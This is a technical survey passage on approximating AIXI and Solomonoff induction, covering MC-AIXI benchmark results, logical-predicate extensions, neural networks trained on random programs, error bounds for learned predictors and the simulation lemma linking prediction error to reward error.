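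The third loss is a shorter planning horizon. Ideally the agent would plan to the end of its life, so it would value an experiment whose results became useful a thousand steps later. MC-AIXI planned between 2 and 12 steps ahead in its tests, so it placed no value on information that would be useful only beyond that horizon. Veness and colleagues compensated by forcing the agent to act at random with a probability that fell over time. In the Cheese Maze this probability was 0.999 × 0.9999^t at step t, so the agent acted almost entirely at random at first and still did so 37% of the time after 10,000 steps.

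*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* proves that, in environments that can be predicted from a fixed window of recent history, the model's predictions and its value estimates for any given policy converge to the true ones. The experiments partly tested how much this convergence helps an agent with limited data and search.

### The experiments

The agent started each of the nine test problems without knowing the rules. Most of the problems were small but tricky. In the one-dimensional maze and the 4×4 grid, every cell looks the same, so the agent can only locate itself by remembering what it has tried. In Tiger, one door hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the right door 85% of the time. The agent also played noughts and crosses against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against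 an opponent with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, against an opponent using an equilibrium strategy.

Veness and colleagues first trained the agent with forced exploration, then switched the exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. They compared MC-AIXI with two other agents that learn from histories. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test shows that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ combines a Lempel–Ziv compression scheme with dynamic programming.

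MC-AIXI matched or beat both Active-LZ and U-Tree on the eight smaller problems, wherever the comparison was possible. Active-LZ improved steadily but learned much more slowly, and it could not run on noughts and crosses because it has to list every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most problems but slowed down as its number of tests grew. It had no public reference implementation, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned it for each problem, and a better implementation might have narrowed the gap.

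The paper's figures for near-optimal play show the resources it required. The last two columns give the average reward per step with ρUCT and with a simpler planner that used the same model.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
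| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These times come from a 2010 workstation with eight cores, and current hardware would be faster. The amount of experience the agent needed is harder to attribute to old hardware. Kuhn poker has a three-card deck and two possible actions, yet the agent took five million steps to reach the best possible average, 1/18 of a chip per round.

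### Separating the planner's errors from the model's

The simpler planner tries each first action many times, follows it with random actions up to the horizon, and picks the action with the highest average reward. It used the same learned model, horizon and number of simulations as ρUCT, so any difference in reward comes from the planning.

There was hardly any difference on most of the problems. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest choice of problems, in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. Extended Tiger is the exception. The agent starts in a chair and can listen only while sitting, but it can open the doors only while standing. It has to listen, stand up and then open the door that the sounds indicated to collect gold worth 30.

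A planner that simulates random follow-up actions undervalues this plan. However carefully the agent has listened, opening a door at random has an expected reward of (30 − 100)/2 = −35, and standing up only makes that possible. Staying in the chair and listening, for a reward of −1 each time, therefore probably looks safest to this planner, which would explain its average of −0.97. ρUCT earned 3.97 per step with the same predictions, so the low score came from the planner, although the −0.97 alone could easily have been blamed on the model.

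Kim and Lee keep context tree weighting but remove the planner. Their agent, AIQI-CTW, uses context trees to predict the total reward over the next few steps directly from the history and a candidate action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Because it learns the return from its own behaviour, it doesn't need to simulate possible futures. On rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, it earned more than MC-AIXI with the same computing time.

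That comparison allowed MC-AIXI very little search: 200 simulations per move in rock-paper-scissors and 40 in the grid, where near-optimal play had earlier taken 5,000 and 500. MC-AIXI also stopped after 10,000 steps, while AIQI-CTW, which ran faster, had 100,000. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result is good evidence that planning took the most computation in the design, but AIQI-CTW still depends on a bounded window of bits.

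### Pacman

The ninth problem was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent had no map and received only sixteen observation bits, which reported the walls around it, ghosts and food in its line of sight, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was in effect. It lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gained 10 for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

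The agent performed better with more experience and with more search. It learned to avoid walls, find food using its limited senses, and run from ghosts chasing it. It did not learn to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

The corridor problem is unsurprising, given that the model's window covers less than four steps and the planner looks only four steps ahead. In an empty corridor, recent percepts are nearly identical, so they give the model little information about the agent's position, and no reward lies within the planning horizon. The agent's failure to hunt ghosts is less clearly due to the model. The reward scheme lists no reward for catching a ghost, so hunting would have to increase reward indirectly, for example through the agent being caught less often later, and that benefit would often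 lie beyond the horizon.

These results show that the agent improved, but not how far it remained from optimal play, because nobody knows the optimal policy for this game. Veness and colleagues did not expect the approach to extend to real images or sound, where a suffix tree would have to be enormous to predict well.

### Letting the model ask better questions

Each node in a suffix tree splits on the answer to one question, such as whether the bit seven places back was a 1. Veness and colleagues had already suggested allowing any yes-or-no question about the history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, built an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, that does this. Its questions are predicates in a formal logic, for example whether the infection rate in part of a population has risen since the last step. The answers form a short list of bits,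 and context tree weighting runs on that list instead of the raw history.

Branching on predicates restores some of the environments that a fixed window excludes, because one predicate can summarise events from any time in the past. Some structured rules also need much smaller trees. The 20-bit parity rule, which needed a million leaves, needs only one branching node if parity is among the predicates. But the agent can only use predicates that somebody has put into the pool.

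The pool of predicates may be large, so the agent first reduces it. It repeatedly draws small random sets of predicates and, for each possible reward, discards those that don't affect whether that reward is likely. The predicates it keeps often enough go into the context tree. Yang-Zhao and colleagues select predicates that help predict reward rather than everything the agent observes, to avoid using the model's capacity on details that don't affect the ranking of actions.

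On four small problems, Φ-AIXI-CTW matched or outperformed U-Tree and a second tree-based method, both of which had the same predicates. The main test was controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, so these conditions alone allow more than 10⁶⁸⁰ states. The agent receives only incomplete and unreliable test results. At each step it can do nothing, quarantine some share of the best-connected people, or vaccinate a group of them.

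The selection step kept mostly predicates about infection rates and how fast they were changing, out of a pool of 1,489. The agent learned to quarantine almost constantly when the vaccine was weak, and ended the epidemic quickly. With a strong vaccine it mostly vaccinated, and quarantined at well-chosen moments. The two other methods did not improve. But the result depended heavily on the selection step. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues used a standard random forest instead, the agent's performance fell during training.

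The agent also made a mistake that more data could not have corrected, because the true environment lay outside its model class. Vaccinating a person more than twice has no further effect, but with the strong vaccine the agent kept paying for extra doses. The selected predicates mainly described the current state of the epidemic, and even the full pool of predicates did not contain enough information to identify who had already had two doses. Vaccination had lowered infections in states that looked the same to the model, so the model gave it a high value every time.

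### Adding models while the agent runs

If the model class is wrong, someone can supply a better one. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, whose mixture can gain new models and lose old ones while the agent runs. Each model is a complete context-tree mixture over its own set of predicates.

It is hard to decide how much weight to give a new model. Each reward multiplies an existing model's weight by the probability the model gave to that reward, so the weight reflects the model's whole record. A new model has no record, so the agent gives it the mixture's record. If the mixture gave the rewards so far a combined probability of 10⁻⁶, the new model starts with a weight of 10⁻⁶. It immediately outweighs an old model that gave those rewards a probability of 10⁻⁹, while a model that has done better than the mixture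 keeps a larger weight until the new model predicts well enough to overtake it.

The agent then averages the models' values for each action and takes the action with the highest average. This differs from expectimax on the mixture because the agent plans separately for each model before averaging. In the earlier two-lever example with two steps, pulling left first has an expected total of 1.23. Averaging separate plans gives 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.32, because the agent makes each plan as if it will know from the second step onwards which environment it is in. An agent that computes values this way has no reason to run an experiment to tell its models apart, because it plans as if it will know the answer anyway.

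Yang-Zhao and colleagues bound the error in these values relative to the best sequence of models that the agent has received:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\rho(h_t)-V_{\mu_t}(h_t)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;4kH^3r_{\max}^2\,\ln N$$

Here μ_t is the best model at step t, k is the number of times the best model changes, N is the number of models supplied so far, and r_max is the largest reward. If k ln N grows more slowly than n, the average squared error goes to zero. This happens, for instance, when the best model changes only a fixed number of times and N grows less than exponentially. But the expectation on the left is taken over histories generated by the models μ_t, so the bound is guaranteed only when one of the supplied models is right at each step.

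In the tests, the agent replaced its lowest-weighted model with a new one every 4,000 steps. The share of informative predicates in the new models started at 5% and rose by five percentage points with each replacement. On a small taxi problem and on the epidemic problem, rewards stayed flat until useful models were added, then rose. They rose faster than in a version where each new model inherited the weight of the one it replaced. On rock-paper-scissors, where two predicates are enough, the constant replacement of models made the agent less stable than U-Tree, although it eventually played optimally.

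In these experiments, a script supplied the predicates instead of a human expert. On the two simpler problems, it drew on predicates already known to be useful. The tests therefore show that the agent can use good predicates, but not whether a person could provide them for a problem that nobody yet understands. The paper calls this reliance on an expert its key limitation, since much of the learning now falls to the expert, and proposes generating predicates automatically.

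## What does a neural network trained to imitate the prior guarantee?

Context tree weighting computes its average exactly, but only over environments that fit in a suffix tree. Researchers can train a neural network on sequences from almost any collection of programs, and its predictions come close to the Bayesian mixture over that collection but don't match it exactly. Most of the theory covers predictors that only forecast the next symbol of a sequence and take no actions. Even in this setting, a small remaining error can make predictions much worse in some environments while barely affecting them on average.

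### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose each training sequence comes from a source ν, which the training procedure picks with probability w. The network ρ receives the sequence but not the name of the source. Training adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, the average of −log₂ ρ(x) over training sequences x. Since x turns up with probability ξ(x), the weighted average over all the sources, the expected loss is

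$$\sum_x \xi(x)\log_2\frac{1}{\rho(x)}=\sum_x \xi(x)\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which no predictor can reduce. The KL divergence is zero if ρ equals ξ and positive otherwise. The mixture therefore has the lowest possible loss, and the excess log loss η of any other predictor is D(ξ‖ρ).

For example, let half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the first coin a weight of 0.9, so the mixture puts the chance of another head at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that always predicted 1/2 would match the mixture on the first flip but use 0.32 more bits on average for the second. Training removes this excess by making the network output 0.82 after a head and 0.18 after a tail. After training, the network's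 parameters stay fixed, but its predictions still change with the history as Bayes' rule requires. Researchers call this amortized Bayesian prediction because the network learns the updates in advance, during training.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument, which assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training will find it. In practice, both assumptions hold only approximately. One test uses data whose order carries no information. On such data, a Bayesian predictor's next prediction must on average equal its current one. In the coin example, the predicted probability of heads is 0.82. It rises to 0.89 after another head and falls to 0.50 after a tail, and the weighted average, 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50, is still 0.82. The review reports that Falck and colleagues found that large language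 models systematically violate this condition.

The training data also determine which sources the mixture contains. Genewein and colleagues note that some prompt makes an ideal predictor concentrate on a task if and only if the task has positive weight in the training data.

### Training on random programs

For a network to imitate the Solomonoff prior, its training data should come from random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way. They generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions, and ran each for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, keeping up to 256 symbols of output. As these limits and the number of samples grow, the distribution of the data converges to the Solomonoff prior. They also cut off the loss where a program's output ended, so the network learns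 the normalised prior, whose next-symbol probabilities sum to one.

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Sampling instructions from a better-chosen distribution increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the mixture remains universal as long as the new distribution gives every finite program a positive probability and any single infinite program a probability of zero. In effect, changing the distribution replaces one universal machine with another.

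For comparison, they also used sequences from random suffix trees and 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They trained five kinds of network, including Transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with a gated memory), in three sizes each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

The suffix-tree data provide the clearest evidence because context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer for them. The largest Transformer matched that answer, and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences four times as long as the training sequences, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

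Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the random programs, so the researchers compared each network's loss with an upper bound based on a shortened version of the program that produced the sequence. Every network's loss was below the bound, but the bound is loose, so this does not show how close the networks came to the mixture. Larger networks did better, and errors grew with program length. Transformers trained only on random programs were also slightly more accurate than chance on the algorithmic tasks.

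Training used 64 million sequences. A source with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ would appear about 61 times, and one with a weight of 2⁻³⁰ would have about a 6% chance of appearing even once. Errors on such sources therefore hardly affect the training loss.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses random networks in place of random programs. The method passes random characters through an LSTM with random weights, passes the output through another, and so on. If one of the possible functions copies its input, each pass keeps at least a fixed fraction of the probability that every string had before. No possible string is lost, and enough passes cover everything a universal machine can print in n steps. But the guaranteed fraction shrinks exponentially with n, so the proof does not extend to the full Solomonoff prior.

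Bloem trained Transformers on about 20 million of these sequences and tested them, with no further training, on Wikipedia, a German book and program code. The Transformers predicted this real-world data better than a model that counts which character tends to follow the last few, and larger Transformers did better still. But on most of the synthetic tests, they did not beat the counting model. One test they failed consists of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, over and over. A one-line program can describe this pattern, so a predictor close to the Solomonoff mixture should learn it quickly. Bloem accepts that "universal" overstates what the trained networks achieve.

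Pre-training did speed up later learning. When Bloem trained one of the pre-trained networks further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it reached roughly its final performance about a million sequences sooner than a network trained from scratch. This comparison doesn't count the 20 million synthetic sequences used in pre-training. Leaving them out makes sense only if many later tasks reuse the pre-trained network.

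### Are language models approximate Solomonoff predictors?

Language models also learn by reducing log loss on varied data. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that these models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt is a sign of a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues support a similar view by pointing out that large networks trained on text can also compress other kinds of data competitively. But the argument from log loss implies that a language model approaches a mixture over the processes that produce its training text, weighted by how often they occur there. This weighting helps with tasks people care about, but it differs from the Solomonoff prior, which weights programs by length.

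Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to link language models directly to the Solomonoff prior M. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor ρ into a compressor that encodes a string x in about −log₂ ρ(x) bits. The compressed string, the language model and a random seed together form a program that prints x and then continues it. Summing 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives a quantity M̄(x). The sum that defines M(x) includes these programs, so M̄(x) is at most M(x). Training shortens the compressed strings, which raises M̄ towards M. Wan and Mei conclude that the model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff's.

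The inequality is correct, but it doesn't bound the gap. It also holds for a predictor that gives every bit a probability of 1/2. A short program prints the first million binary digits of π, but that predictor needs about a million bits to encode them, so its M̄ is too small by a factor of nearly 2^1,000,000. A language model that failed to recognise the digits would do no better.

Lower bounds on a prior's probabilities also do not bound its predictions, because each prediction is a ratio of two probabilities. Wan and Mei show that M̄, a prior built from a language model, makes the same predictions as that model once the ratio of its values is normalised. They give no error bound for the approximate equality that connects this result to M itself. They also build the model's parameters into the universal machine, so the length of each program does not count them, though there may be billions.

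Closing the gap would require a bound on η, the excess log loss relative to the Solomonoff mixture. Nobody can measure η directly, because that requires the entropy of an uncomputable mixture. Suwandi also warns that neither a low training loss nor good predictions on unrelated text establish such a bound.

### What a small error can do in one environment

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study what would follow if η were known. Their universal mixture includes only environments that keep producing symbols, so it has no missing probability. Let S(μ, ρ) be the model's total expected squared error in an environment μ with prior weight w. They prove that

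$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2\tfrac1w}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{w}}\Big)^2$$

which is of the order of log(1/w) + η/w. The log(1/w) part is the cost of working out which environment one is in, and even the exact mixture pays it. The η/w part comes from the approximation.

For η = 0.001 bits and w = 2⁻²⁰, log₂(1/w) is 20, while the penalty term η/w is about 1,049. The total error is at most 13.9 for the exact mixture and at most about 941 for the learned model.

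The proof compares μ with the mixture ξ, and then ξ with ρ. The classical guarantee limits the total squared gap between μ and ξ to ln 2 times log₂(1/w). The total squared gap between ξ and ρ is at most η ln 2 on average over sequences from ξ. But μ has weight w in ξ, so a history can be up to 1/w times as likely under μ as under ξ, and the average gap over sequences from μ can be up to 1/w times as large. The square roots of the two totals behave like distances, so adding them gives the formula.

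Li and Teng also show that the order of this bound is the best possible without further assumptions. They take an environment that always prints the same sequence, and a prefix y of that sequence that the mixture produces with only a small probability q. They build a bad model that copies the mixture everywhere except in the N steps after y, where it gives each bit a probability of 1/2.

This model has a low training loss because training sequences begin with y only with probability q. Each spoiled prediction adds at most one bit of log loss when y appears, so the excess log loss is at most qN. A model allowed an excess of η can therefore spoil η/q predictions. But in the chosen environment, y always appears. The correct next bit has probability 1 and the model gives each bit 1/2, so each spoiled prediction has a squared error of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. With q = 2⁻²⁰ and η = 0.001, the model can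 spoil 1,048 predictions, for a total squared error of 524. The upper bound for an environment whose weight is also 2⁻²⁰ is 941, which is less than twice that total.

The construction works in the universal mixture only if some environments have prefixes about as improbable as the environments themselves. Li and Teng find such environments using strings made of m ones, a zero and then m arbitrary bits. There are 2^m such strings for each m but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one string has no description shorter than m bits. The environment prints that string and then zeros forever, and its description is only a constant number of bits longer than the string's. No string in the collection is the start of another, so the mixture can give each one a probability of at most roughly 2 to the power of minus its description length. Therefore q and w differ by at most a constant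 factor, and the error can reach the order of η · 2^K(μ) in infinitely many environments. These environments are very easy to predict after the opening string, but the bad model gives each zero a probability of 1/2 until its allowance runs out.

A computable model can also fail this way. Suwandi rounds the bad model's probabilities to fractions and stores them in a finite table, which preserves the order of the error. Suwandi also shows that poor coverage can multiply the penalty when an agent chooses its own actions.

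The construction shows what a low training loss allows, but a network trained in the ordinary way may distribute its errors quite differently. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that errors grew with program length, but this does not establish how a trained network distributes its errors, since even the exact mixture tends to make more errors when the program is longer.

### The average over environments

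Averaged over the prior, the same approximation is almost harmless. Li and Teng prove an exact equality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S(\mu,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S(\mu,\xi)+S(\xi,\rho)$$

The last term is at most η ln 2, which is about 0.0007 in the example. The equality holds because the mixture's prediction is the weighted mean of the environments' predictions, and moving away from a mean adds the square of the distance moved to the average squared error. With the two coins, after one head, the environments predict heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their weights are also 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture predicts 0.82, which has an average squared error of 0.0576. A prediction of 0.80 has an average squared error of 0.0580, which is larger by 0.02².

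The same quantity limits how many environments there can be in which ρ departs far from ξ. If η is 0.001, the environments in which the total squared error between them exceeds 1 have a combined weight of at most 0.0007. At most 726 environments of weight 2⁻²⁰ fit within that limit, while the prior could contain about a million environments of that weight. A benchmark that averages over many common tasks could easily miss all 726.

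The result holds when error is measured by squared error or KL divergence, but not by squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Suppose a source that prints only ones has weight 3/4 and a source that prints only zeros has weight 1/4. The mixture gives a 0.75 probability that the first symbol is a one, but a prediction of 0.9 has the lowest average squared Hellinger distance.

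### When the test differs from the training data

Real use seldom matches the training distribution. Suppose the test gives each environment at most C times its training weight, and let ξ′ be the exact mixture for the test weights. Li and Teng bound the learned model's average excess error, relative to ξ′, by

$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\Big)^2$$

If C is 1, this is the average-case bound. If the test consists of a single environment, C is 1/w and this is the earlier single-environment bound. The table gives the values in between for η = 0.001.

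| Largest increase in weight, C | Bound for the exact training mixture | Bound for the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 941 |

For moderate shifts, most of the bound comes from the change of weights, which would also affect the exact mixture. The approximation starts to dominate the bound when C is well above 1/η (1,000 here).

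A designer who knows which family of rare environments matters can give it more weight in advance. If a share λ of the training sequences comes from that family, C is at most 1/λ for a test on that family alone, however rare it was originally. With λ = 0.1, the bound for the family is about 2.6, and the bound for the original distribution is still small, at about 0.12. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning a network on new tasks while replaying some of its old training data.

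These figures depend on the network still achieving η = 0.001 on the new mixture of data, which may be harder to learn. They also apply only to the average over the family, so the network can still make large errors in an environment that is rare within the family.

Li and Teng also propose two changes to the loss, with proofs but no experiments. If the training sequences have category labels, training can reduce the excess log loss of the worst category. The excess error in a category is then at most ln 2 times that category's excess log loss, however rare the category is. Without labels, training can raise each sequence's log loss to a power p before averaging, so that rare sequences with very high losses count for more. The penalty term then changes from η/w to its p-th root, but the two penalties are not directly comparable because η now measures the excess in the new loss.

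### Finite data and the choice of machine

So far η has been the excess loss on the whole distribution, but a real training set is a finite sample. A trained network can assign probability zero to an event missing from the sample, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Li and Teng give the example of a fair coin and a network that can represent only two models, "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". If all m training flips are 0, training selects "always 0". The chance of this is only 2^−m, but the expected KL divergence is infinite for every m.

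Squared error avoids this problem because it cannot be infinite over a fixed number of steps. With m training sequences of length n, the expected average excess squared error is at most

$$\eta_{\text{rep}}+\eta_{\text{opt}}+C\,n\,e^{-cm}$$

where η_rep comes from the network's limited capacity, η_opt from imperfect training, and C and c are constants (this C is unrelated to the one in the table). The last term falls exponentially with the amount of data, which looks encouraging. But the proof requires an accurate estimate of the probability of every possible sequence. If all 256-bit sequences are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the bound becomes informative only after more than 2⁵⁰⁰ training sequences. It therefore gives no useful figure for η in a real network. The result also assumes that test sequences are no longer than training sequences, and the Transformers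 in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments failed when they were.

The choice of universal machine matters more for a learned model than for the exact mixture. Suppose description lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits. The prior weights then differ by a factor of at most 4^c, so the exact mixture's excess error grows only in proportion to c, while the learned model's penalty can grow as 4^c · η. With c = 10, the factor is 1,048,576, and the last row of the table gives the resulting bounds. A translator between two realistic programming languages takes far more than 10 bits. The penalty is only an upper bound, but one cannot assume, as the classical theory often does, that the choice of machine has little effect.

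### The limit on computable predictors

Suwandi proves that no single computable predictor can keep its KL divergence from the universal mixture bounded at all horizons. The proof constructs a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, it calculates the predictor's probability for the next bit to within 1/8 and picks whichever bit looks less likely. The predictor therefore gives each actual bit a probability of at most 5/8, and the first H bits together at most (5/8)^H.

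Since the predictor is computable, so is this sequence, and the mixture gives it some fixed weight w. The mixture's probability for the first H bits never falls below w, while the predictor's shrinks towards zero. It follows that

$$D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\;\ge\;0.678\,wH-1$$

over H steps, where 0.678 is log₂(8/5). The divergence grows without limit, so no computable model can satisfy Li and Teng's condition for the universal mixture over an unlimited future. Only the finite-horizon versions of their results can apply to a real network.

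This obstacle is negligible at any practical horizon, though. A program for the defeating sequence has to contain the predictor, so its weight w is tiny. If the predictor's shortest description takes 1,000 bits, w is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the lower bound stays negative for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Errors from limited capacity, data and training will matter long before then.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's harsher conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. It adds that even the ideal way of learning a universal prior from data is incomputable. This is a serious objection to any claim about all computable environments over unlimited time, but it does not rule out a small average error over a fixed horizon.

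### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) uses a similar construction, published by Hilary Putnam in 1963, to argue that two standard defences of the Solomonoff prior conflict. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that all Solomonoff priors almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that people can use computable approximations.

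The convergence result requires the priors to agree about which events have zero probability. Putnam showed that every computable prior gives zero probability to some infinite computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. For example, a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives zero probability to an endless run of zeros, while another prior may be certain of it. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior rules out an event that another allows, the second must give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they learn from the same data.

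One could require all acceptable approximations to agree about what has zero probability. Neth answers that they would then all exclude the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid. One could also reply that an agent's real prior is Solomonoff's and the approximation is only a tool for calculating. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it can neither represent nor act on. This seems right for a trained network, because its choices depend on the probabilities it outputs, whatever prior its designers had in mind.

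The dilemma is less serious over a finite horizon. Suppose two networks each have an η of at most 0.001 relative to the same mixture. By a standard inequality between KL divergence and total variation distance, each differs from the mixture by at most 0.019 in the probability of any event within the horizon, so they differ from each other by at most 0.037. Their predictions may still differ sharply after histories to which the mixture assigns little probability.

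A designer can also accept a narrower prior. Bloem points out that a mixture over a restricted class, such as all programs that run in polynomial time, can be computable and still predict nearly as well as any member of the class in the long run. Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, because the mixture lies outside the class. The designer gives up universality, as Neth says one must, and instead assumes that the world's data come from reasonably fast processes, which is a much weaker assumption than most in statistics.

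Neither response removes the dependence on the choice of machine. After ten zeros, a prior based on an ordinary language favours another zero, while a prior based on a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is the shorter program may favour a one. Two networks could each imitate one of these priors almost perfectly and still make opposite predictions about the eleventh bit. With exact priors, more data would almost surely settle the disagreement, but Neth's argument implies that this is not guaranteed for the networks. In either case, an agent may have to act on its prediction of the eleventh bit before more data arrives.

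## How do small prediction errors become errors in expected reward?

A planner estimates a plan's value by averaging over the futures its model predicts, so errors in the predictions become errors in the average. We can study this step alone by holding the policy π fixed. The same history then leads to the same action in the true environment μ and in the learned model ρ, and μ and ρ differ only in their percept probabilities.

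Suppose that after every history the model's prediction of the next percept is within total variation distance ε of the truth. Its predictions of the first t percepts, taken together, are then off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove this for Markov models, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their argument also works for whole histories. It uses the overlap between two distributions, which is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of the two probabilities, and which equals one minus the total variation distance. If O with subscript t is the overlap for the first t percepts, then

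$$O_{t+1}=\sum_{e_1\ldots e_t}\sum_{e}\min\big(\mu(e_1\ldots e_t)\,\mu(e\mid ha),\;\rho(e_1\ldots e_t)\,\rho(e\mid ha)\big)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,O_t$$

where h is the history containing those percepts and a is the policy's next action. The inequality holds because the smaller of two products is at least the product of the smaller factors. The overlap starts at 1 and keeps at least a share 1 − ε at each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)^t.

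If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step t can be wrong by no more than the total variation distance over the first t steps. Adding this up over the horizon gives

$$\big|V_\mu^\pi-V_\rho^\pi\big|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\;=\;H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

When εH is small, this is close to εH(H + 1)/2, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the possible error.

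### A machine that never breaks

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step and never breaks. The model is correct except that it assigns a 1% chance, before each reward, to the machine breaking for good. Under the model, the expected reward at step t is 0.99^t. Over 10 steps, the model predicts a total of 9.47 instead of 10, an error of 0.53. Over 100 steps, it predicts 62.8 instead of 100, an error of about 37.

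These errors equal the bound because all the misplaced probability goes to histories that can't happen and stays there, and each of those histories loses the full reward at every remaining step. Reducing the error over 100 steps to about 1 would require a chance of breaking of about 0.0002 per step, 50 times smaller.

The same one-step error can cause a much smaller error in expected reward. Suppose a second model gives the machine a 1% chance of missing each payment, whether or not it missed the last one. Over whole sequences, this model is as far from the truth as the first, because the machine always pays and both models give probability 0.99^t to t payments in a row. But the second model underestimates expected reward by only 0.01 per step.

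| Horizon | Error if the predicted fault is permanent | Error if the predicted fault lasts one step | εH(H + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1.0 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 5,005 |

Errors can also cancel. If a machine pays half the time and the model predicts a chance of 0.51 on odd steps and 0.49 on even ones, the predicted expected total is correct over any even number of steps. If the model is wrong only about the colour of a lamp on the machine, and the colour affects nothing else, the value error is zero.

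An exact formula covers all these cases. In lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson gives it for Markov models. For histories and a finite horizon, it becomes

$$V_\rho^\pi-V_\mu^\pi=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\sum_{e}\big(\rho(e\mid h_ta_t)-\mu(e\mid h_ta_t)\big)\big(r+V_\mu^\pi(h_ta_te)\big)\Big]$$

A mistake that moves probability from one future to another changes expected reward by the probability moved times the difference in value between the two futures, so moving probability between equally valuable futures has no effect. In the 10-step example, the first mistake moves 1% of the probability from a future worth 10 to one worth nothing, which lowers expected reward by 0.10. The last mistake lowers it by only about 0.009, because just one payment is left and the model already assigns some probability to the machine having broken. The average is over histories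 that the model generates, some of which may never occur in the real environment.

### The simulation lemma

Researchers call bounds of this kind simulation lemmas. The original comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They wanted an algorithm that explores a Markov environment only until its model is good enough to plan with, so they had to work out how good that is. They proved that the model's estimate of any policy's return is within d of the truth if every transition probability and every average reward is accurate to within an amount of the order of

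$$\Big(\frac{d}{N\,T\,G}\Big)^2$$

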